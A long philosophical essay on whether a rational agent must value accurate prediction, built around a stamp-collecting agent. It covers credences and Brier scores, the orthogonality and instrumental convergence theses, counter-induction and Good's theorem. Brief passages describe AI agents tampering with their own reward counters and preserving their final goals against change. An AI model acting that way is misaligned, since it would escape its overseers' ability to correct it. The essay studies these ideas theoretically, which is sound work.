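# Whether a rational agent must aim at accurate prediction

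## Two kinds of rationality and two kinds of goal

Whether a rational agent must aim at accurate prediction is a question about how an agent's beliefs bear on its goals. In the broad sense common in decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it expects them to bring about. This includes people and perhaps firms, animals and machines. Choosing well seems to require good expectations, but an agent can depend on accurate predictions without having accuracy as a goal, so this requirement alone does not show that a rational agent must pursue accuracy. Decision theorists, epistemologists (philosophers of knowledge and belief) and theorists of artificial intelligence have each worked on some part of the question, often in different vocabularies.

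A stamp collector that wants only to get as many stamps as it can is a useful test case. It buys them at auction, and it can accurately predict weeks ahead which lots will sell cheaply and at what price each rival will stop bidding. If as many stamps as it could ever have bought began to arrive free by post, it would stop forecasting immediately and wouldn't miss doing it.

Stamps are the collector's terminal goal (also called a "final goal"), something an agent wants for its own sake. Forecasting is an instrumental goal, something an agent wants as a means to something else it wants. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, says that instrumental goals in a well-functioning mind last only as long as they are useful. It gives the example of a coffee-fetching robot that avoids trucks because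 it can't deliver the coffee if it is run over. The robot doesn't need to fear death to do this, and if wrecking itself were the best way to get the coffee delivered, it might do that more readily than a person would. Likewise, the collector relies on its forecasts at every sale, but if they stopped being useful, it would give them up more readily than a hobbyist who enjoyed them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, put the distinction into a small formal model in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). The model has a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

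$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} U(o)\,P(o \mid a)$$

In his example, someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent gives her the drug. The utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself, which is valuable only because it raises the probability that she survives. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the drug would lose that value, but the agent's goal would not change. Likewise, the collector's utility function counts only stamps, and its skill at forecasting affects only the quality of its probabilities.

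An agent that cared only about spreading its genes would still eat, because it could see that it had to survive to reproduce. Yudkowsky describes how some people miss this and suppose that the agent would starve unless somebody gave it a separate terminal goal of eating. It is the same mistake to say that the collector cannot forecast well unless it values forecasting for its own sake. Yudkowsky offers the model as an idealization, though, and thinks that human minds separate means from ends rather badly, so a human collector with twenty years of auctions behind him might well have grown fond of forecasting. The model shows that the indifferent collector is coherent, but it is no evidence that such collectors are common.

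An agent can use forecasting without valuing it, which is easiest to see in a machine whose whole procedure is known. Nick Hay imagined one in *The Stamp Collecting Device*, quoted at length on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *Nick J. Hay, M.S.* The device runs for one year with a connection to the internet. It has a model of the universe that gives the likelihood of each state of the world, predicts incoming packets of data and simulates the effects of outgoing ones. For every possible sequence of outgoing packets, the device predicts the final state of the world and counts the stamps in it. It then sends the sequence with the highest count. No real machine could search every sequence, so this is closer to a definition than to a design. The procedure involves prediction at every step but never rewards the device for predicting correctly.

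Such a machine has only its own predictions to go on, but it can still want stamps rather than high *predicted* stamps, which are an inner state. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares 2015) argues this with a robot that philosophers keep misdescribing as maximizing a counter in its memory. When an experimenter offers it either one stamp or a large increase in the counter, it takes the stamp. It ranks actions by the outcomes its model predicts, and the model predicts that tampering with the counter leads to no stamps. Soares allows that one could build a machine that does maximize its counter, but that machine would choose the increase. The difference matters for the collector because an agent that wants stamps has a motive to keep its predictions accurate, whereas one that wanted high predictions would have a motive to corrupt them.

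The word "rational" also has two senses. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), Yudkowsky defines epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose definitions appear in *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, defines epistemic rationality by evidence instead. On his account, people display it when they believe what their evidence strongly supports and refrain from believing what their evidence makes improbable. In most circumstances the two definitions pick out the same habits, since following the evidence usually leads to accurate beliefs. They differ when the evidence is misleading. A careful bidder misled by a forged catalogue holds false beliefs, but it would be odd to call her irrational for holding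 them. It is therefore better to follow Kelly and take epistemic rationality to be believing in proportion to one's evidence.

Instrumental rationality is taking effective means to one's ends, whatever they are. Whether a means counts as effective may depend on the agent's beliefs or on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a drinker who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If she intends to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, her intention coheres with her desire and her belief, but on a theory that ties reasons to the actual circumstances, she has no reason to drink it. A stamp collector that bids on a forgery it believes is genuine is in the same position. Accurate beliefs are useful to anyone with goals largely because they ensure that what looks like a means to the agent really is one.

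The collector does well by both standards. Its beliefs follow the sale records, and it bids accordingly. Another bidder could meet one standard and fail the other, for instance by forecasting every lot correctly but being too nervous to bid.

### Accuracy, prediction and truth

Most of the collector's beliefs about next week's sale are a matter of degree. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident an agent is in a proposition. Someone who is 70% sure they switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 that they did. Accuracy is how close credences are to the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. A scoring rule measures this closeness. The best-known rule goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had been arguing about how to verify forecasts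 for more than half a century.

The Brier score of a credence is its squared distance from the outcome, and lower is better. A credence of 0.8 in rain costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles both figures.)

Because the distance is squared, an agent gets the lowest expected score by adopting the credence that the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.8, holding 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to certainty has an expected score of 0.20, and a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the weather. In general, if the evidence supports *p* and the agent adopts *x*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)², which is lowest when *x* equals *p*. Anyone who wants a low Brier score therefore has no motive to exaggerate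 or hedge, but the calculation does not show that anyone has a reason to want a low score.

An agent that cares only about truth still has to settle how bad a false belief is compared with how good a true one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) considers beliefs that an agent simply has or lacks, and gives *R* points for a true belief, minus *W* for a false one and zero for suspending judgment. An agent with credence *p* then expects to gain by believing when *p* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). This threshold is 0.6 when *R* = 2 and *W* = 3, and two thirds when *R* = 1 and *W* = 2. So if two such agents share the same evidence and the same credence of 0.65, the one using the first pair of values should believe and the one using the second should suspend judgment.

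Accuracy is also easy to confuse with truth and prediction. A belief is true if the world is as the belief represents it, which Yudkowsky pictures as a map that matches the territory. Accuracy extends this idea to degrees of belief on any subject. Prediction is narrower because it concerns only observations that have not yet been made.

A belief about the past can be accurate without predicting anything. Yudkowsky's example is the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head, to which the laws of probability apply just as they do to the position of a bookcase in the next room. A credence about those hairs can be close to the truth or far from it, even though nobody will ever count them. Beliefs about the past often do predict what will turn up in the archives, but they don't have to. Suppose the collector has an accurate belief about a private sale in 1862, and the only record of the sale burns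 tonight. The belief will be just as accurate tomorrow, though no future observation will bear on it.

An agent can also predict well while holding false beliefs about the nature of things. Imagine a woman who lives in a computer simulation and is convinced that no computer is involved. She has learned the simulation's regularities so well that her forecasts of what she will observe earn a perfect Brier score, yet she is wrong about what kind of world she lives in. As Yudkowsky remarks, true models usually predict better than false ones, but her case is an exception. An agent that wants good predictions need not want the truth about everything. The collector needs good predictions only about stamps and whatever affects their price.

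### Four claims about prediction as an aim

"Is accurate prediction a necessary aim?" can mean at least four things, and the collector answers some of them and leaves others open.

The strongest reading, the final-value claim, is that every rational agent values accurate prediction for its own sake. The collector is a counterexample because it proportions its beliefs to its evidence and takes effective means to its end, but values prediction only because it helps it get stamps. A defender can refuse to call such an agent rational, but would need to argue for that. Yudkowsky's warning about definitions applies here, because building a love of truth into the word "rational" only raises the question of why anyone should care about rationality in that sense. The defender can instead deny that a very capable collector of this sort could exist, which would mean disputing the orthogonality thesis,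 the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

A more modest reading is the means claim, that every rational agent has *reason to seek* accurate prediction as a means. This fits the collector in the auction room, which loses stamps with each bad forecast. It is less clear whether the claim still holds once the stamps come free by post. The collector may still benefit from foreseeing whether the deliveries will stop, or whether the roof will leak on the albums. But perhaps some goals are so easy, or some situations so secure, that nothing worth foreseeing remains. Because the claim covers every rational agent, the auction example alone cannot establish it.

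The competence claim is that every sufficiently capable agent *contains* a predictive model, whether or not it wants or seeks one. Hay's device contains one because Hay included it in the description. The collector presumably contains one too, since it is hard to see how else it could foresee prices so reliably, but this is an inference from one case. An agent might also come with a model so good that it never had reason to look for a better one. The competence claim would be true of that agent, but the means claim would give it little guidance.

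The standard claim is that anything with beliefs is rightly assessed by their accuracy or evidence, whatever it wants. Suppose that a year into the free deliveries, the idle collector hears one rumor and becomes certain that auction prices have doubled. Nothing it wants depends on this. The belief still looks badly supported, and if prices have in fact stayed flat, its Brier score is 1, the worst possible. Epistemic utility theory allows this verdict because it scores credences by a purely epistemic value and leaves the agent's practical interests aside. Anyone can calculate the score, but people can still dispute the word "rightly", because a bad score might be a criticism the collector has some reason to heed or only a measurement, like its height. The standard claim might be true even if the other three were false, and the collector's indifference does not refute it.

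"Mistaken" is as unclear as "necessary". The collector is mistaken about prices if it believes the rumor and the rumor is false. The harder case is the indifferent agent in general, meaning any agent that has neither accuracy nor prediction as a terminal goal. Such an agent may have made no error about the facts or about the means to its ends. Whether it can still be mistaken in not caring about accuracy or prediction depends on whether an agent can have reasons that do not come from its goals.

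## Whether intelligence leaves goals and standards of evidence free

The stamp collector is a counterexample to the final-value claim only if an agent like it could exist. A defender of the claim might accept that an unintelligent collector could care only about stamps, but think that a highly intelligent one would come to value accurate prediction for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence doesn't require this. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, where each point is a possible agent. For example, an enormously intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only to calculate digits of pi.

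Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Prediction is part of the definition, so a highly intelligent agent is good at predicting, whatever it wants. The thesis is about what an agent uses its skill for, so it isn't evidence that a highly capable agent could manage without predictive skill. The sand counter could be as good a forecaster as a machine that valued truth, though it would probably spend most of its effort predicting tides and erosion.

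If the thesis is true, a superintelligent stamp collector could follow its evidence and choose its means well while having no final goal except stamps. The final-value claim would then fail, at least for rationality in those two senses. Bostrom comes close to this conclusion when he warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share scientific curiosity and other values that people associate with wisdom and intellectual development. The means claim could still be true, because an agent that places no final value on prediction may need it to achieve its other goals. Bostrom expects agents with very different goals to want better cognition as a means.

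Some philosophers use "rational" in a richer sense, in which an agent can be irrational because of what it wants. Derek Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares about his future experiences in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the hedonist could still be extremely intelligent. He is concerned with what different systems would do, and a system can be powerful without meeting any demanding ideal of reason.

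A philosopher could criticize the collector as Parfit criticized the hedonist, by arguing that a fully rational agent would care about truth and that the collector is irrational not to. The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute this criticism, because it concerns only intelligence in the thin sense. It doesn't settle the standard claim either, since someone can agree that a brilliant mind might want nothing but stamps and still hold that its beliefs are rightly assessed by their accuracy or evidence.

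### Whether the indifferent collector is possible

A natural objection to the thesis is that if truth is worth having for its own sake, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover this and therefore begin to want truth. David Hume held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the collector could make the discovery and still want only stamps.

Bostrom points out that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. High intelligence might not bring the motivating belief, or the desire for stamps might be strong enough to override anything the belief made the collector want. The second reply works well as an account of how the collector will behave, but it is less help against the final-value claim, because a collector that wanted stamps overwhelmingly and truth a little would still want truth for its own sake. Refuting that claim requires a collector that doesn't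 want truth for its own sake at all, which means either accepting Hume's view or supposing a mind that never acquires the belief.

In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis. He begins by observing that scientists' ethics have been "all over the map", with Darwin humanitarian, Newton vindictive and Edison commercially belligerent. These examples are reasonable evidence that intelligence doesn't determine morals, but poor evidence about whether intelligent minds can lack curiosity, because people who become scientists tend to be curious.

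His theoretical arguments are stronger. One of them uses AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI predicts its future inputs and chooses the actions that lead to the most reward, using the same method whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, although computable approximations exist that would need impractical amounts of computing power. If someone tied the reward to the number of stamps in the world, the agent's goal would still be reward rather than stamps, much like the counter-maximizing machine that Soares distinguished from a true stamp collector. This hardly matters for the final-value claim, because reward isn't accuracy either.

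Armstrong then imagines a physically impossible super-agent that has unlimited resources and wants stamps. To get them, it tries to design a smaller agent that could exist in our universe. Anyone who thinks that no efficient real-world agent could have this goal must hold that even the super-agent would fail. They must also hold that a human society with huge resources and strong motivation would fail after a million years of trying, and that no reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such an agent. All of this is very hard to believe for a goal as ordinary as getting stamps.

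The argument makes it plausible that an efficient agent could pursue stamps, but the counterexample needs an agent that pursues stamps and has no interest in truth for its own sake. Perhaps the best design for a finite agent includes some curiosity, because working out in advance which facts will be useful takes a lot of work, and a general liking for facts is an easier substitute. A perfect calculator would not need the substitute, but real agents might. Even so, this would show only that curiosity is a useful feature to build in. An agent without it would presumably still be possible, but a little less efficient.

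The thesis has exceptions, and Armstrong says outright that it is false "taken literally". An agent that wanted to be much less efficient might start out at any level of intelligence, but it wouldn't stay there long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. Bostrom makes the same exception for a mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid". Other goals refer to intelligence indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would prefer the agent to be less efficient. A goal can also be too complex. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function as an intelligent being on any reasonable timescale. Armstrong therefore restricts the thesis to goals of feasible complexity that do not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence.

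Another possible exception is the goal of having inaccurate beliefs, since an agent that wanted its own forecasts to be wrong would have a motive to ruin the skill it was using to pursue that goal. But the collector has no terminal preference about whether its beliefs are accurate, so none of these exceptions applies to it.

### Minds that do not divide neatly

Armstrong treats a goal as something a designer could replace without changing the rest of the mind. Proponents of the obliqueness thesis deny that goals can be separated from the rest of a mind in this way. They reject what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, according to which making an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. They also reject the opposite extreme, that all agents converge on the same goals as their intelligence increases. In their view, an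 agent's goals tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but different agents need not end up with the same ones.

Proponents of obliqueness argue in part that learning changes the concepts in which an agent's goals are expressed. The stamp collector starts out wanting small gummed pieces of paper. Once it knows enough about physics and the postal service, it has to decide whether it also wants postage codes that people print at home, or an atom-for-atom copy of a Penny Black. Its original goal may not settle this, and if the collector has to decide by further reflection, what it wants then depends partly on how intelligent it is. Proponents doubt that an old goal can be satisfactorily carried over into a new picture of the world, though the failure to find a way so far is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

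A more technical argument starts from the fact that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Suppose the collector must choose between a north and a south saleroom, and thinks a good consignment is equally likely to have gone to either. The collector wins 10 stamps by going north if the consignment went there, 6 by going south if it went there, and none by choosing the wrong saleroom. The expected number of stamps is 5 for north and 3 for south, so the collector goes north.

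A second agent has a credence of only 0.2 that the consignment went north. It values each stamp at 2.5 if the consignment went north and 0.625 if it went south. Its expected value is 0.2 × 10 × 2.5 = 5 for going north and 0.8 × 6 × 0.625 = 3 for going south. The collector gets the same figures, and the two agents would agree about any other choice that depended on the same consignment. But if the consignment did go north, the collector's credence has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second agent's has 0.64. Someone who saw only their choices could not tell which agent had the more accurate beliefs.

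This complicates the idea of an agent that has accurate beliefs but doesn't care about accuracy, since its behavior alone may not show which part of it is belief and which is value. But there can be other evidence. Hay's stamp-collecting device has one part that predicts the state of the world and another that counts the stamps in it, and anyone who could read its program would know which was which. Human brains are much messier, and proponents of obliqueness doubt that they contain a value component unaffected by language and reflection.

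They find a similar mixture in logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of betting market among computer programs. If a statement can't be proved or disproved, its probability may approach any of many values, rather than the single right answer one might expect a belief to approach. But the probability also keeps changing as the algorithm reasons more, whereas a terminal goal is supposed to stay fixed.

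These arguments count against the strong form of orthogonality, but they give much less support to the final-value claim, which is about every rational agent. If agents' goals change in many different ways, some agents may never come to value truth for its own sake. Proponents also argue that intelligent agents tend toward consistent preferences because others can exploit inconsistent ones, for example by charging an agent for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it started with and less money. But an agent can have perfectly consistent preferences without valuing truth for its own sake, for example if all it ultimately wants is stamps.

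Agents with a terminal interest in learning might still survive and compete better than others. That would make the indifferent collector rare, which matters a good deal for forecasting what future machines will be like, but not impossible. An agent also has some reason to keep its final goals from drifting because, as Bostrom notes, it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

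### A forecaster that expects the opposite

If goals can vary so widely among intelligent agents, perhaps standards of evidence can too. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky describes possible counter-inductors, minds that think something is less likely to happen again the more often it has happened.

An urn of red and white balls makes the difference exact. Someone draws a ball, notes its color, puts it back and draws again, so the chance *p* of red stays the same, but nobody knows what it is. If every value of *p* is equally likely at the start, then after *r* red and *w* white draws the probability that the next ball is red is

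$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,r+1}(1-p)^{w}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,r}(1-p)^{w}\,dp} = \frac{r+1}{r+w+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 9 reds in 10 draws, it gives red a probability of 10/12, or about 0.83. The counter-inductor swaps the colors and uses (*w* + 1)/(*r* + *w* + 2), which gives red 2/12, or about 0.17.

Suppose red's true chance is 0.9. The expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 plus the squared distance between the forecast and 0.9, which is about 0.094 for Laplace's rule and 0.628 for the reversed rule. An agent that ignored the draws and stayed at 0.5 would score 0.25, so the counter-inductor does far worse than if it had learned nothing. With more draws, the counter-inductor's forecast for red approaches 0.1 and its expected score rises toward 0.73, while the score for Laplace's rule falls toward 0.09.

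Even if the counter-inductor doesn't care about its bad scores, its predictions also win it fewer stamps. Suppose each agent bets on the color it thinks more likely and wins one stamp whenever it is right. Over the next hundred draws, an agent using Laplace's rule can expect about 90 stamps and the counter-inductor about 10. If the prizes were coins and the first agent wanted coins, it would win about 90 of those instead. Changing an agent's goal therefore doesn't reduce its ability to get what it wants, but changing its standard of evidence can remove most of that ability. This asymmetry holds only relative to an environment, in this case an urn with a steady chance of red.

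The counter-inductor could avoid the loss by using the trick from the salerooms. If it counted a stamp won on red as worth 5 and a stamp won on white as worth 1/5, it would value a bet on red at 2/12 × 5 = 10/12 and a bet on white at 10/12 × 1/5 = 2/12. It would then bet on red like everyone else. But these values are right only for a record of 9 reds and 1 white; after 19 reds and 1 white, the factor would have to be 10 instead of 5. The agent would in effect be doing induction with its goals, because its values would have to change with the evidence by exactly the amount that an ordinary learner's beliefs change.

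### Why the record does not persuade it

Showing the counter-inductor its own record will not persuade it to change its method. Suppose it has been right about 1 of the last 10 balls. It applies its rule to that record and concludes that its next forecast has a 10/12 chance of being right. Yudkowsky imagines asking such minds why they keep using a method that never seems to work, and they answer that it has never worked for them before. An ordinary inductor that has been right 9 times in 10 also gives itself a 10/12 chance, and it too bases that confidence on its record.

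The counter-inductor's forecasts obey the laws of probability, so they don't contradict one another. They would even be exactly right for a different urn, one that starts with one red and one white ball, where each drawn ball goes back in along with a new one of the *other* color. After *r* reds and *w* whites, this urn holds *w* + 1 red balls and *r* + 1 white ones, so the chance of red is exactly what the reversed rule gives. After 9 reds and 1 white, the counter-inductor has an expected Brier score of about 0.14 in this urn, against 0.58 for someone using Laplace's rule.

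The second urn, which adds the other color, has only about a 1 in 19,600 chance of producing 9 reds in 10 draws. For the ordinary urn, where the chance of red is fixed but unknown and all values are equally likely, the probability is 1 in 11. That result therefore favors the ordinary urn by a factor of nearly 1,800. An agent that began with a credence of only 0.01 in the ordinary urn and 0.99 in the second would end up about 95% sure that the urn was ordinary.

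So giving even a little credence to the ordinary urn would be enough to correct the counter-inductor's view. But it gives none, and under the usual rule for updating, no amount of evidence can raise a credence of zero. The draws look to us like overwhelming evidence against its view of the urn, but it sees them as a strange run of luck that makes white even more likely next time. Criticizing it for starting with a closed mind appeals to a standard about starting points that it does not accept.

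Yudkowsky also imagines minds that think simpler theories are *less* likely to be correct, but this preference is harder to apply consistently. If there are infinitely many theories, but only finitely many at each level of complexity, their probabilities can't keep rising with complexity, because they must sum to 1. Beyond some point, every theory must have a very low probability. This mathematical limit on standards of evidence is loose, because an agent could still favor complexity among the first billion theories it considered, which would be enough to ruin most of its science.

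### Justifying a rule by its record

The ordinary inductor is in a better position at the urn, but it has trouble explaining why anyone should trust its rule. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow can point out that it has risen on thousands of earlier days. If asked why the future should resemble the past, they can say that it always has, but that answer assumes the principle in question. The counter-inductor's defense of its own rule is circular in the same way.

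The circle is an instance of an old puzzle called the problem of the criterion. We seem to need some known truths to test whether a method reliably tells truth from falsehood, but we seem to need a reliable method to know that they are truths. Stopping at an assumption that needs no justification would end the regress, but then it is unclear why other people cannot stop at assumptions of their own.

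Yudkowsky's response in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* is to keep examining the assumptions with whatever reasoning one has. To decide how far to trust his brain, he considers how well it works in practice and where it came from. Natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna rather than for mathematics, so he expects it to make mistakes. But he also thinks natural selection would have quickly eliminated brains that expected the opposite of whatever they had observed. He admits that this relies on the same brain and ways of reasoning that he is examining. He argues that nobody can examine their own thinking without using it, and that trusting something else, such as a computer program, would also be their own decision.

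An inductor can sensibly proceed this way without declaring induction immune to criticism, because it could examine its methods and find faults in them. For example, it might learn that its memory exaggerates runs of luck, and correct for that. But none of this gives the counter-inductor a reason to change its mind. It would take the argument from natural selection, for instance, only as a sign that brains like its own, having failed in the past, will now have some success.

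Yudkowsky has also argued that no argument could persuade every possible mind, because for any argument one can describe a mind that doesn't respond to it in the right way. Lewis Carroll made a similar point with a tortoise that accepts *X*, and accepts that *X* implies *Y*, but will not conclude *Y*. Adding the premise that *Y* follows from the other two doesn't help, because the tortoise accepts that too and still doesn't conclude *Y*. It has to make the inference itself, and no list of premises can do that for it. Since deduction faces the same difficulty, the failure of arguments to persuade a counter-inductor is not a special problem for induction.

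Some methods are better than others even if not everyone can be brought to accept them. A magic eight ball that always answered yes-or-no questions correctly would be a perfect method for finding out the truth, even if most people had never heard of it and the rest thought it was a toy. Similarly, Laplace's rule does well at the ordinary urn whether or not the counter-inductor agrees to use it. Skeptical arguments often get much of their force from confusing whether a method is reliable with whether everyone can be brought to accept it.

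David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem can seem to make the two rules equally good again. Roughly stated, it holds that if every possible world counts equally, all learning methods make the same average number of errors on cases they haven't seen. The urn is a small example. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven draws, exactly two begin with any given first ten draws, one ending in red and the other in white. If the inductor always guesses red after 9 reds in 10 and the counter-inductor always guesses white, each is right in exactly half of the possible continuations.

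Their Brier scores are equal too, at about 0.36. But an agent that always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25, which is better than either, so the tie does not extend to every forecast under every scoring rule. More importantly, counting all sequences equally makes a strong assumption about the world, that every draw is an independent toss of a fair coin and the past therefore carries no information about the future. Nobody who accepted that would have any reason to learn from experience. The theorem does show that induction can't be superior to counter-induction in every possible world, and that its success depends on regularities in the world we live in. But our evidence of these regularities comes from experience, and we need induction to extend that evidence to the future.

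Some formal learning theorists try to avoid the circle by showing that someone who prefers simpler theories will, in the worst case, reach the truth with fewer errors and changes of mind than someone who uses a different rule. Their argument doesn't assume that the world is probably simple. But it supports the preference only for those who want to reach the truth with few errors and changes of mind. It gives an agent that has no use for the truth about some question no reason to prefer simpler theories about it.

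### Whether purpose comes before truth

Some writers, who call their view metarationality or postrationality, conclude from the problem of the criterion that purpose comes before truth. They argue that nobody can establish a criterion of truth without circularity, so people must choose one by how useful it is for some purpose. On this view, truth matters a great deal because true beliefs are so often useful, but a person has no other reason to favor it. If this is right, the indifferent collector differs from the rest of us only in recognizing that usefulness is its only reason to favor truth.

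The obvious reply is that questions about usefulness are no easier than questions about truth, because an agent has to know something about the world to know what is useful. To work out which standard of evidence will win it the most stamps, a stamp collector must predict what would happen if it used each one, and it needs a standard of evidence to do that.

Defenders of metarationality answer that observation alone doesn't settle matters, because people need a model to interpret what they observe. Suppose a man does a rain dance ten times, and it rains the next day seven times. He thinks the dance works most of the time, as many medicines do. A skeptic points out that it is the rainy season, when it rains on about seven days in ten anyway. They agree on the observations but disagree about what to compare them with. The example shows that evidence needs interpretation, but not that the dancer's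 purpose should decide the interpretation. If he wants rain for his crops, he has good reason to find out whether the skeptic is right.

The two forecasters at the urn both want stamps, so their goal also can't determine which of their rules to use. The inductor expects its own rule to win more stamps because that rule has won more so far. The counter-inductor expects the reversed rule to win more because that rule has won so few. If each chooses the standard of evidence it expects to win the most stamps, each will keep the one it has.

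## What accurate belief is worth to an agent with other goals

Agents that disagree about almost everything may still share an interest in good information. The two forecasters at the urn could not agree on a rule, but either would want to look at the next ball before betting on it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom generalized this idea in his instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. Better cognition is one of these aims, because an agent that reasons better is more likely to achieve its final goal, whether that is collecting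 stamps or calculating digits of pi.

Self-improvement looks especially worthwhile because a system that learns faster will perform better from then on, as Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk*. He also expects self-improvement to go further than competition in removing exploitable inconsistencies from an agent's preferences. Competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, while a machine that could inspect its own design could look for every possible weakness and repair those that didn't take too many resources to fix. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, describes rational systems as a kind of attractor that other systems approach as they gain resources.

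Consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate. The counter-inductor's probabilities are consistent, so no bookie could draw it into a set of bets that was certain to lose, but it still loses about nine bets in ten at the ordinary urn. Bostrom also doubts that agents have a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. An agent that never bets, or expects to meet no clever bookies, loses little by leaving some in place and saves the effort of removing them. Showing that accurate beliefs are worth having requires an argument about information itself.

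### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it acts. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that L. J. Savage had proved a form of this result in 1954 and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Suppose the collector can afford either a sealed album or an open packet. The album is equally likely to hold ten stamps or none, and the packet holds six. Without more information, the album is worth 5 stamps on average and the packet 6, so the collector buys the packet. A clerk then offers it a free note about the album, which has an 80% chance of being right whether the album is full or empty. After a favorable note, the album is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the collector buys it. After an unfavorable one, the album is worth 2, and the collector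 buys the packet. The two notes are equally likely, so reading the note before buying is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. If the note were always right, reading it would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

Reading the note gains the collector one stamp on average, but it can still do harm. One time in ten, the note will be favorable about an empty album, and the collector will end up with nothing instead of six stamps. Four times in ten, it will lead the collector to a full album, with four more stamps than it would have had without the note.

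For the general proof, let *P*(*s*) be the agent's credence in a state *s*, *U*(*a*, *s*) the utility of act *a* in that state, and *e* a possible result of the observation. An agent that chooses now gets the value of the single act that is best on average:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s) = \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e)$$

Here *EU*(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of the act once the agent has learned *e*. An agent that looks first can choose a different act after each result:

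$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e)$$

The act that was best before an observation is still available afterwards, whatever the result. The agent will switch only to an act that is at least as good given that result, so on average over the possible results it cannot do worse than it would have without the observation. It does better on average if some possible result would make another act better than the original one.

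In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. Suppose a government wants to maximize the nation's total after-tax income. It can do at least as well by choosing a tax regime for each state as by imposing one on the whole country, because it can use whichever regime works best in each state, including the one it would have imposed everywhere.

The proof holds whatever the utility function counts, so it applies to the sand counter as well as to the collector. But it doesn't show that accuracy has value of its own. Suppose the packet holds nine stamps instead of six. Even after a favorable note, the album is worth only an expected 8 stamps, so the collector buys the packet whatever the note says. The note is therefore worth nothing to the collector, even though it improves the collector's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. A note would have to be more accurate to be worth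 anything. One that was always right would be worth half a stamp, because the collector would then buy the album whenever it was full.

Even with the six-stamp packet, a more accurate note is not always more useful. If the note is right with probability *r*, where *r* is at least 0.5, it is worth 5*r* − 3 stamps when *r* is above 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 60% therefore brings the collector no stamps.

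Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to observations that shift an agent's credences without making it certain of anything, as when a buyer glimpses a label in poor light. Skyrms shows that the details of the observation hardly matter, provided the agent regards the coming change in its credences as learning. Roughly, this means that if the agent were told its later credence would be 0.8, it would adopt 0.8 now. Its present credence is then the average of those it might come to have. In the example, a credence of 0.5 becomes either 0.2 or 0.8. The best act is then worth 6 or 8, and the average of 7 is more than the 6 the agent could get at 0.5.

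The counter-inductor can use this proof too, because it uses only the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the collector thinks the clerk's notes are right 80% of the time, but they are wrong 80% of the time. It will expect 7 stamps from reading the note and get 4 on average, which is worse than buying the packet without reading the note. The theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to welcome whatever it regards as evidence, but whether its beliefs become more accurate depends on whether its standards of evidence suit the world.

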